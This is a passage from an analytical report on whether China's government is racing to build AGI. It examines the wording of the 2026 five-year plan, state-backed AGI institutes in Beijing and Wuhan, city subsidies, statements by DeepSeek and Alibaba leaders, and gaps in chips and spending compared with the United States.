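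That next sentence helps settle what the disputed term means here. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who contributed to DigiChina's collection, translates the clause as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions that emphasise human-like intelligence. But the drafters use a different phrase, 通用大模型, in the Chinese text of the adopted plan for the general-purpose models that Chinese companies already sell. Because there is no need to explore a path to models that already exist, the clause probably refers to something more capable. AGI is therefore a reasonable translation, although the drafters neither defined the term nor mentioned human-level ability.

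English translations can make the clause sound firmer than it is. EUCLERA's translation reads "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "actively". It also describes China as seeking "a dominant position of technological development" and "strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". Both phrases translate 抢占制高点, to seize the commanding heights, the same metaphor that the State Council used in 2017. Someone reading only the English might take them as references to decisive strategic advantage.

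Chinese officials use "explore" (探索) when they want people to try something without promising that it will work or become policy. Elsewhere, the plan uses the word for spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren, longer research grants and ways of sharing the revenue from data. Schaefer suggests two reasons for the caution about general AI. The government may doubt that training ever-larger models is the only route to it, and may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The first reason fits the city of Beijing's 2023 measures, which supported research on routes to general AI other than large language models.

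| Goal | Verb in the plan | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and three other fields | 采取超常规措施 | Take extraordinary measures |
| AI Plus | 全面实施 | Implement fully |
| AI theory and core technologies | 加快突破 | Speed up breakthroughs |
| AI agents, multimodal models | 鼓励 | Encourage |
| General AI | 探索 | Explore |
| Very large computing clusters | 论证建设 | Assess the case for building |

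### A second phrase about general intelligence

Costigan writes that the clause is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI, but a phrase in a box on frontier science is arguably closer. One of the goals listed there under brain science is to 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a much firmer verb than "explore", and "general intelligence" is harder to interpret as meaning a versatile chatbot.

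The phrase comes at the end of an item that is mostly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases. Other items in the box include a deep-sea station and defences against asteroids. The item gives no date, budget or standard for judging whether a system is generally intelligent, so a laboratory prototype might satisfy it. The phrase does show that Beijing wants scientists to pursue general intelligence by a different route from Silicon Valley's. This makes it better evidence that the state wants AGI than the clause in chapter 12 is, but not better evidence that the state is racing to build it.

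### Signs of greater ambition

The "extraordinary measures" are the strongest sign of urgency in the plan. The drafters want them to produce "decisive breakthroughs" in six fields: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not among the six, although it depends heavily on integrated circuits and basic software. The following section lists it with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy as a frontier field in which China should strengthen research. The drafters use the word "extraordinary" (超常规) about AI once, in a passage on setting up university courses.

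To explain these measures, Trivium China cites an article published alongside the plan in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's training school for officials. The article names the American and European chips acts as examples of unconventional means, because they use legislation, massive subsidies and local production requirements. Trivium infers that officials should feel free to move faster and use more tools, but notes that no document from the legislature's session explicitly orders a huge new subsidy programme. On this evidence, the extraordinary measures are meant to end dependence on foreign suppliers, by methods that the Party thinks its rivals already use.

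In DigiChina's collection, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics points to the plan's military language, quoting "storm heavily fortified positions" and the goal of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". The first metaphor (攻坚) is so common in official Chinese that it also appears in the plan's passage on reducing poverty. The second phrase deserves more weight because the drafters also write that hegemonism and power politics are a growing threat and that rivalry between major countries is intensifying. They expect rough seas and even dangerous storms, which Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, takes to mean both world affairs and the Party's problems at home.

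This language clearly shows that the government regards technology as part of an international contest. But the sentence about strategic initiative concerns the country's whole development and does not mention AI. The methods it lists are removing bottlenecks, strengthening weak points and concentrating on China's own affairs. Chorzempa compares it with the American AI plan, which uses stronger wording and aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

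Very large computing clusters would matter more in an AI race than slogans. The plan's verb for them is *lunzheng* (论证), which means to examine whether a project is justified and feasible before approving it. The plan also uses the term for a costly western route of the canal system that carries water from south to north, and for an international research station on the moon. The term can describe projects China takes seriously, since it has been preparing for the moon station for years. But a government that believed AGI would decide the balance of power and might arrive by 2027 would be unlikely to spend part of a five-year plan studying whether to build the clusters.

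Most of the plan's other instructions on computing are about avoiding waste. Writing for DigiChina, Schaefer explains that the government wants to pool computing power nationally, stop local officials from building unnecessary data centres and move organisations onto large commercial clouds. A state-backed institute puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. Schaefer attributes the focus on efficiency to American export controls, since the state can improve the use of existing chips faster than it can improve chipmaking. A network of scattered data centres can run models for many customers, but is a poor substitute for a single cluster when training a very large model. The plan therefore does more for AI Plus than for AGI, though this is partly because China is short of good chips.

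### Subdued plan or organising logic?

Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one, from 2021. AI has clearly become more important to Chinese planners, as one would expect after ChatGPT, but the count shows little about what they want it for. If he included the boxes, the one on AI Plus alone has more mentions than the entire 2021 plan, because its title and six headings contain the term. The usual Chinese term for general AI appears once.

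Paul Triolo, who had interpreted the 2025 Politburo study session as the start of a contest for AI supremacy, describes AI in the new plan as the "organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". He notes that the drafters connect it to science, factories, culture and public services, and back it with computing power, data and state purchasing. He adds that Chinese banks are expanding their loans to technology companies, some by around 30%. His description fits the chapters on industry and technology but overstates AI's role in the whole plan, much of which is about consumption, ageing, farming and pollution.

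In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Chen calls the government's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models by March 2026. According to Caixin's AI-generated summary of the article, the government is cautious because it fears job losses, and state funding favours industrial automation over frontier research. The plan is consistent with such a fear. Under it, officials are to strengthen AI's effect on job creation and introduce large models into government offices safely, prudently and in an orderly way.

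The two readings are compatible. Triolo is struck by how widely the planners want to use AI, and Chen by how little they promise about frontier AI. Both observations are correct, and together they describe a government that wants to lead in AI mainly by using it widely.

Costigan best explains the clause on general AI. She calls the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thinks it equally significant that they exist. The premier's annual work report, delivered at the same session of the legislature, did not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researchers' pursuit over several years, but not pressing enough for a one-year programme. This counts strongly against the idea of a race, in which a delay of months could mean losing and this year's work would matter most.

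Even if her reading is right, Chinese companies may be less patient than Beijing. She notes that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. Ben Murphy of CSET says the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes, partners and spending on state-funded projects. This is the opposite of a Manhattan Project, in which the government picks the goal and commandeers the scientists. But a company that wanted AGI could use that freedom, and perhaps some of the state's money, to pursue it without an order from Beijing.

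The drafters also want to manage AI's risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. Such rules are further evidence against a race, although they may not slow developers much. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains that under the "trigger-based regulation" proposed for new industries, officials let companies proceed, then intervene when concrete risks emerge.

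### Putting the clause into practice

The plan gives general AI no budget, responsible agency or deadline, so these would have to come from later documents. One participant in the online discussion of the clause expected "more concrete policy docs in the coming months". General AI might be pursued through the set of major science projects for 2035 that the drafters want to start early. Beijing does not publish all its research programmes, so a project could also begin without a public announcement.

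Local governments have turned the plan's broader goals for AI into their own programmes. The opening goals of Chongqing's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), include numerical targets for industry and adoption but not for the "major breakthroughs" promised in core technologies. In August, 中国电子报 (2026), a newspaper for the electronics industry, wrote that the core of AI Plus was to put applications first and connect technical breakthroughs closely to industry's needs. It also acknowledged that China was still catching up in some technologies and did not have enough computing power.

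A mayor with sales and adoption targets to meet has more reason to subsidise factory software than AGI research. Research institutes have different incentives, and some were working on general AI with government support well before it appeared in the plan.

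## State-funded research on general AI in Wuhan and Beijing

The strongest evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI comes from research institutes in Beijing and Wuhan. Their directors say openly that they are trying to build it, and ministries and city governments began supporting them before ChatGPT made the subject popular. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), a CSET study, treats AGI as a national goal and these institutes as a means of reaching it. The institutes are clearly pursuing AGI, but the Politburo may not share that goal.

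### Zhu Songchun's institute in Beijing

Zhu Songchun, a specialist in computer vision, returned to China in September 2020 after many years in American universities and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city government and the national ministries of science and education backed it, according to the Jamestown Foundation. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. BIGAI has room for 1,000 staff and has recruited about 30 leading scientists who trained at American and British universities. In 2023 it set up a national key laboratory for general AI with Peking University, according to its brochure. China has hundreds of national key laboratories, so that status shows official approval but not exceptional priority.

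Zhu calls his approach "small data, big task". A large language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Zhu wants a system that learns from far less data, as a small child does, and can then do many kinds of task. He thinks this requires embodied AI, which controls a robot or a figure in a simulated world and learns from what happens when it acts. He also gives the system values, meaning standards that motivate it to act without instructions. For example, an agent that values tidiness might look for a cloth after spilling milk.

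The institute at first rejected large language models as the wrong approach and too expensive. By March 2025, Zhu was comparing them to the human subconscious and proposing to build systems for thought and decision-making on top of them.

In 2024 the institute unveiled Tong Tong, a simulated little girl. Zhu told Global Times (2024) that it had the complete "neural and value system" of a child of three or four and would one day pour tea and keep people company. The claim rests on Zhu's word, and it is a very large one, since a real three-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house and learn a new game within minutes.

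### A new "Two Bombs, One Satellite"

Zhu sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. In March 2023 he proposed that it treat AGI as a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, he compared AGI's influence to that of the atomic bomb and expected it to disrupt military affairs, industry and government. He said that if China achieved AGI first, it would be the country's "ace in the hole" in international competition.

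Zhu was therefore calling for much the same race that Americans accuse China of running. He complained that Microsoft had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI and planned to add $10 billion. But the programme he wanted did not yet exist, and his own institute would have been an obvious recipient of its funding.

The conference's more than 2,000 members submit thousands of proposals a year, which the government is free to ignore. At the same meeting, the software entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi wanted a Chinese counterpart to the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, and Kou Gang, a professor of big data, wanted to link the country's computing centres in one network. Kou's idea is the closest of the three to what the government has since done.

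Zhu may have had some influence, since eight weeks later the Politburo told officials to attach importance to general AI. But no public programme on the scale of the bomb project followed. A year later, he was presenting AGI as a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi's slogan for growth through technology (CGTN, 2024). *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes him still calling it a "key battlefield".

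By March 2025 the director of China's best-known AGI institute was warning of "chaotic investment" in AI and a "severely inadequate understanding" of it among government agencies, according to Cai (2025). He would have had little reason to complain in public if the leadership had accepted his proposal.

Zhu also wants China to take its own route. In an interview that CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that an American "narrative" discourages investment in other countries by presenting data, computing power and chips as barriers they cannot overcome. CSET's translator chose "general purpose" because Chinese writers who use *tongyong rengong zhineng* usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. Hannas and Chang, also at CSET, think the term means AGI. They are right about Zhu, who models his systems on the human mind,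 but the translator's view may better describe how officials use it.

### The Wuhan programme

The work in Wuhan began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and the city's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a general AI platform for local factories, businesses and laboratories. An institute called Wuhan AI Research opened that December with plans for 200 researchers. It helped develop Zidong Taichu, a multimodal model that reportedly has 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

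Peking University set up another institute in the same zone in November 2022, with Zhu as its chief scientist. Its main project is a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people. The developers combine data about individuals, groups and public services, give the simulated people values, and let them interact in a three-dimensional model of their surroundings. Officials could test a policy on the virtual population and watch its long-term effects. Zhu described version 1.0 at a forum in October 2024 and suggested using it to monitor the movement of people and warn of problems early.

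Hannas and colleagues report that the developers expect AGI to emerge from a cycle of use and learning. AI working in factories, offices and public services gathers data on how people and machines behave, learns from it and becomes more useful, so the city uses it more widely and it gathers more data. Nobody has shown that this will produce AGI, and a system could learn a great deal about Wuhan's traffic without learning to do mathematics.

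The study also finds that the developers build in values partly to ensure that whatever the AI learns conforms to the Party's priorities. Any AGI the project produced would therefore be designed to serve the Party. But Chinese regulators already require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" (The Strategist, *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion*, 2024), so ideological training is not a sign that a system is heading towards AGI.

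Hannas and his co-authors suspect that the simulator is linked to the "city brain" systems that Chinese cities use for management and surveillance. Zhu denies that it is one of these systems. Either way, a city government that wanted better crowd control would have a reason to support the simulator even if it thought AGI was impossible.

They also expect Beijing to extend the programme across China if it succeeds. Wuhan has tested national technology policies before, and a pamphlet from Zhu's institute there shows the simulator expanding from communities to "country and civilization". They cite a January 2025 call for proposals from the National Natural Science Foundation, the main state funder of basic research, as confirmation of state backing. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations based on physical principles but does not mention Wuhan or a simulated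 society. Elsewhere in the call, it asks for "humanlike" learning and brain-inspired AI. The call is good evidence that the national government funds several approaches to more general AI, but not that it has chosen Wuhan's approach.

### The scale of the computing

The Wuhan study gives figures for computing power but no budget for the programme. The city's AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. If the figure refers to the arithmetic normally used to train AI, the centre was about as powerful as 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000.

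Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI needed about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022. If the Wuhan centre did nothing else and ran at 40% of its maximum speed, the same job would take

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

The largest training runs of 2025 were probably at least ten times bigger than GPT-4's.

| Computing in Wuhan | Claimed capacity | Time to train GPT-4 | Time for a run ten times larger |
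|---|---|---|---|
| AI Computing Center | 400 petaflops | 4 years | 40 years |
| China Mobile's centre | 1,500 petaflops | 13 months | 11 years |
| Whole city, as projected for 2025 | 30,000 petaflops | 19 days | 6 months |

The last row is unrealistic because the city's machines are in separate centres, serve many customers and may not all be suitable for training. But it suggests the chip shortage is only part of the explanation. Wuhan expected to have a lot of hardware, and there is no public sign that anyone has concentrated it on a single attempt at AGI. The AI Computing Center alone was serving 300 companies by late 2024.

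This comparison is less fair to Zhu, since the point of "small data" is to avoid enormous training runs. *AI gets a mind of its own*, a feature supported by his institute, BIGAI, emphasizes DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for under $6 million. If a new method made AGI cheap, modest spending would prove little about the leadership's ambitions. However, a leadership that expected such a breakthrough could easily afford dozens of institutes like Zhu's.

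### AGI measures in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen

*Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023) describes policies that the three cities released within a few weeks of the Politburo's statement on general AI. All three have since expanded these policies, and Shenzhen has given figures for much of its support.

| City and date | Measure | Money or target |
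|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2023 | 21 measures for general AI, with a wider AI plan | Core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan by 2025 |
| Shanghai, 2023 | Cheaper loans for AI projects until 2027 | Up to 1.5 percentage points off the interest rate |
| Shenzhen, 2023 | Action plan on computing power, technology and talent | AI fund of 100 billion yuan |
| Shenzhen, December 2024 | Two years of incentives | Up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models; 200 million for their use |
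| Shenzhen, February 2025 | AI and robotics fund | 10 billion yuan |
| Beijing, February 2025 | Embodied AI plan | 10,000 robots; an industry worth 100 billion yuan |
| Shanghai, April 2025 | "New Generation AGI Innovation Tasks" | No total announced |

The figures for Beijing are targets for the size of its industry, not budgets. The largest actual investment is Shenzhen's 100 billion yuan fund, which *Shenzhen Racing into the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Li and Zhuo, 2023) describes as dedicated to AI in general. Such funds usually buy stakes in many companies over several years.

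Much less money is available for training models. Shenzhen's 500 million yuan a year was worth $68.6 million, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the city was offering all its companies combined less per year than OpenAI had spent on one model. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that some training runs then in progress cost closer to $1 billion.

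Shenzhen also limits what each company can receive. Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) reports that the city would pay up to 60% of a company's computing costs, with a limit of 10 million yuan. A company reaches that limit after spending about 17 million yuan ($2.3 million) on computing. The subsidy would help a start-up adapt an existing model, but would make almost no difference to a company training a frontier model. The city's "model vouchers" go to companies that buy AI services, and cover at most 30% of the price, under rules from the Shenzhen Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau.

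### Fashionable words in local plans

The official English version of Beijing's 21 measures (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) uses "AGI" throughout. City officials planned to apply "AGI technologies" to medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and customer support in finance. They could not have meant human-level AI, which did not exist. One of the 21 measures covers new paths to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired systems. Six cover applications, and most of the others cover computing power, data, large models and regulation. Outside that one measure, the word "general" adds little to the document's meaning.

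According to a summary on the Chinese technology site Laoyaoba, Shenzhen's action plan of March 2025 similarly aims to seize the "strategic opportunity" of general AI, but its targets for 2026 are over 3,000 AI companies, more than ten start-ups worth at least $1 billion each, and more than ten business incubators. The city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has large data centres and wants customers for them, hosted a "general AI" competition in December 2023 that attracted over 120 companies.

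Local officials can adopt a new phrase within days. On 5 March 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for faster development of "future industries" and included embodied AI in his annual report for the first time. Two days later, *Shenzhen to Set Up USD6.9 Billion State-Backed Fund to Boost AI, Robotics* (He, 2025) reported that Shenzhen was planning a 50 billion yuan fund in line with the premier's call. *China’s Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about ten provinces and cities also wrote embodied AI or intelligent robots into their work reports. Provinces usually publish these reports before the premier delivers his, so some probably copied each other or followed earlier hints from ministries.

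Lower levels of government copy too. *石景山区促进人工智能大模型产业发展行动计划（2024—2025年）*, a draft plan for large models from the government of Beijing's Shijingshan District, cites the Party centre, the State Council and the city's AI plan. District officials hoped the new industry would help make Shijingshan a landmark of urban renewal. No one appears to have counted how often such plans use "general AI" as a slogan, but these examples show that the number of documents containing the phrase is a poor measure of the state's interest in AGI.

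Some documents go beyond the slogan. Shanghai's 2025 tasks divide AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence, which suggests that somebody had thought about how to reach it. An October 2024 national guide for grading embodied systems makes AGI the fifth and final stage.

### Has AGI become central to Beijing's strategy?

In the Jamestown Foundation's article on AGI, Matthew Johnson presents these local programmes as part of a national plan. He argues that Beijing treats the spread of AI and the pursuit of AGI as "mutually reinforcing". Wider use brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs would let China control general intelligence without depending on foreigners. On this view, Beijing's emphasis on applications, which others cite as evidence against a race, is part of its strategy for reaching AGI.

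Embodied AI is the best support for this argument. A factory robot earns money and also collects the experience that Zhu's method needs. For this reason, Hannas, Chang and their co-authors think China can pursue both goals at once, and they quote many Chinese scientists who regard embodiment as a path to AGI. But an official who cared only about wages and an ageing workforce would also have reason to subsidise robots. Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts these domestic problems first and mentions that embodied AI could "in theory" bring a lead in the race to AGI. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) likewise treats embodied AI mainly as a policy for transforming the robotics industry.

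Johnson's reading of central documents is less convincing. He concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, but says Xi's speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". He also claims that the industry ministry wrote AGI into industrial strategy at a June 2025 meeting. But the phrase he quotes from the official account, 通用大模型, means general-purpose large models, which Chinese companies were already selling. He treats the AI Plus targets for smart devices and agents as targets for "applied AGI", although the State Council did not mention AGI. Counting every reference to a versatile model as a reference to AGI would make his theory impossible to disprove.

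In October 2025 he expected "more prescriptive targets on compute, model capability, and agent deployment" in the short run. But the five-year plan adopted the following March called only for exploration of general AI, and none of its main indicators covered computing power or models.

His best evidence is the early support from national ministries, which shows that interest in AGI goes beyond ambitious mayors. But governments fund many kinds of speculative research without making them national priorities. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and other parts of the US Defense Department supported Zhu's work with several grants while he was in Los Angeles, but this did not mean that the White House had decided to race to AGI.

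### A "controlled intelligence explosion"

The title of a 2024 article in The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), makes the bolder claim that China plans to start an intelligence explosion and keep it under control. A government with such a plan would probably be seeking decisive strategic advantage.

However, the phrase appears only in the title, and the article contains no evidence of such a plan. It describes Xi's hope that technological leaps will revive the economy, strengthen the armed forces and raise China to the top of the global order. In a June 2024 letter, for example, he wrote of AI's "profound impact" on economic development and human civilisation. He could expect all of this from factory automation, better software and military drones.

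Most of the article is about what holds China back. Laws on data and censorship make it harder to develop models, and job losses from AI could threaten social stability. The Strategist concludes that the biggest obstacles are ones "the party-state itself has imposed". Some officials wanted looser rules, and Premier Li called for a "relaxed environment" for the industry. But a government betting the country's future on an intelligence explosion would probably not keep restrictions that slowed its developers.

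## Chinese AI companies, chips and state money

Companies rather than state institutes build China's most capable AI models. Some company leaders want superintelligence, but the state gives Chinese AI companies far less money than American companies spend, divides it among many firms, and has told some of them not to buy chips that would help them. A government racing to superintelligence would probably concentrate its best researchers and most of its advanced chips in a few very large projects.

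### What company leaders say they want

Liang Wenfeng, who made his fortune with a hedge fund, founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), he said his goal was "advancing the technological frontier" rather than quick profits, and that China lacked confidence and well-organised talent more than capital.

An unofficial transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors, leaked in July 2026, gives more detail about Liang's plans. He has not confirmed it. In the extracts translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), he says that each DeepSeek model should first help build the next one, which he calls the fastest route to AGI. He expects progress to become "non-linear" as AI speeds up AI research. He thinks the main thing missing is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training,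 and admits nobody has found a working method.

Liang's plan resembles the first step in the argument for decisive strategic advantage, in which AI takes over AI research, but it lacks the later steps. He talks to his investors about coding agents, prices, business customers and, eventually, robots, but not about weapons or overpowering other countries. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked minutes, finds that he doesn't sound as if he is racing against time. His researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their hours on projects they choose themselves. He expects the United States to stay ahead in capability for now while China drives down the price of AI, as it did with many manufactured goods.

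In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (also known as Eddie Wu), told the company's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and that AI would advance to superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before. Wu described three stages: general intelligence, systems that act on their own, and systems that improve themselves. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) reports that he expected AGI to free people from 80% of routine work and superintelligence to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers".

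Wu may well believe what he said, but he was also selling cloud computing, which gave him a commercial reason to say it. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that, in the same speech, he predicted that only five or six global cloud platforms would survive and said that Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

### Why a company's aim is not the Party's

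The Jamestown Foundation takes Wu's speech as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence both attainable and necessary. It argues that under the "new national system" the government builds computing centres and funds research, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are expected to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

Chinese companies follow official priorities, and the Party can punish those that don't. In 2020, regulators stopped the share listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. But these cases also show that a large Chinese company can spend years pursuing something the Party turns out not to want. Wu's speech, though good evidence of Alibaba's ambitions, is therefore only weak evidence of the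 Politburo's.

Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) confirmed from a regulatory filing that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first external funding round, at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, 10 billion from the internet company Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, and 1 billion from the state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Because of that last investment, Liang was not quite right when he told his investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking the remark literally, since he was probably trying to assure them that he would manage their money carefully.

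The state fund supplied about 2% of the money and would own roughly 0.3% of the company, but it reportedly got better terms than anyone else. The other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership run by Liang, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* cites a report by The Information, which Reuters could not verify, that the state fund bought its shares directly and kept its vote and the freedom to sell. The stake is too small to control DeepSeek, but it gives the state a formal position inside the company. That could be useful if Beijing later wanted more influence, though the Party could put pressure on Liang without owning any shares.

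### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are close behind American ones, though estimates of the gap vary by task. In late September 2026, the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis that combines the results of several tests. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, reported a score of 46.3 for its own new model, ahead of other open-weight models, though closed Chinese models may do better.

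The gap may be smaller in hacking. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American sanctions, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The committees conclude that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, but their own example suggests a lag of about five months, which is only slightly shorter.

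The committees say that much of Chinese companies' apparent progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. They allege that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. Chan agrees that this is a serious problem but doesn't think it fully explains China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations. To the extent that the committees are right, China is less likely to reach superintelligence first, because copying the leader's answers helps a developer stay close but does little to help it overtake.

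### Chips and computing power

Compute is China's greatest weakness. In "Silicon to Sovereignty", the AI chapter of its 2026 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that China is still well short of sovereignty in AI. According to UA.News, the commission concluded that China has not overcome its difficulties with logic chips, memory chips, the machines that make them, or CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use.

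Public estimates of total computing power are rough, and some are old. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and China about 15%. The count leaves out undisclosed clusters and the foreign machines that Chinese companies rent.

China is further behind the United States in making AI chips than in how many it has, as many of its chips came from Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best AI chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. But American chips are improving too, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that all the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. He expected that percentage to fall in 2027.

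The minutes of Liang's meeting suggest that Huawei allocated 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. By the two makers' published figures, an Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The allocation is therefore equivalent to about 8,000 H100s, less than a tenth the size of the American clusters of 2024. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, these chips could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about ten weeks, but a training run ten times larger would take about two years.

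Huawei sold more of these chips to bigger internet companies than to DeepSeek. Liang said those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably Nvidia chips that American rules forbid it to have. He was buying from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry. It would be odd for Beijing to let Huawei divide scarce Chinese chips among competitors if it were gathering them for a single large project.

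Chinese companies also use restricted American chips, though nobody knows how many. Reuters identified Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use them, according to World Journal. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Other Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, including in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department tried to stop this with a new rule on 16 November. Chinese companies therefore want more compute than they can legally get, but not necessarily for AGI, since companies that sell ordinary chatbots need chips too.

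### Spending

Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, by a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in the spring. Alibaba has promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI infrastructure over three years, and says it will go beyond that. It would be misleading to compare the two totals directly, because one covers four companies for one year and the other covers one company for three. Per company and per year, the figures are:

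Alibaba: $53 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $18 billion

Average of the American four: $725 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $181 billion

On average, each company in the American group therefore plans to spend about ten times as much as Alibaba. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the American figure includes Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, while Alibaba's covers only its AI infrastructure. Land, labour and electricity are also cheaper in China. If Alibaba spent twice what it promised and each dollar bought 50% more in China than in America, the ratio would fall from ten to between three and four, which is still a large disadvantage. The assumption about prices is generous, because chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre, and good chips are not cheaper in China.

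The table shows that public money does not close the gap. It includes ByteDance's plan for 2026, as the Financial Times reported it in December 2025, and three programmes that the state and a state-owned bank announced in 2024 and 2025.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Four American companies' capital spending | $725 billion | 2026 |
| ByteDance's capital spending | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | 2026 |
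| Alibaba's AI infrastructure | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) | Three years |
| Bank of China's finance for the AI industry | 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) | Five years |
| State chip fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | Many years |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Many years |

The four American companies will spend as much as the whole national AI fund about every four days. The chip fund is nearly six times as large as the AI fund, which fits the five-year plan's call for "extraordinary measures" on chips and exploration of general AI. Bank of China's trillion yuan comes to about $27 billion a year, far less than the American companies will spend. It covers everything from chips to robots and consists largely of loans. Because loans must be repaid with interest, the bank's managers are more likely to lend to a data centre with paying customers than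 to a laboratory trying to achieve continual learning.

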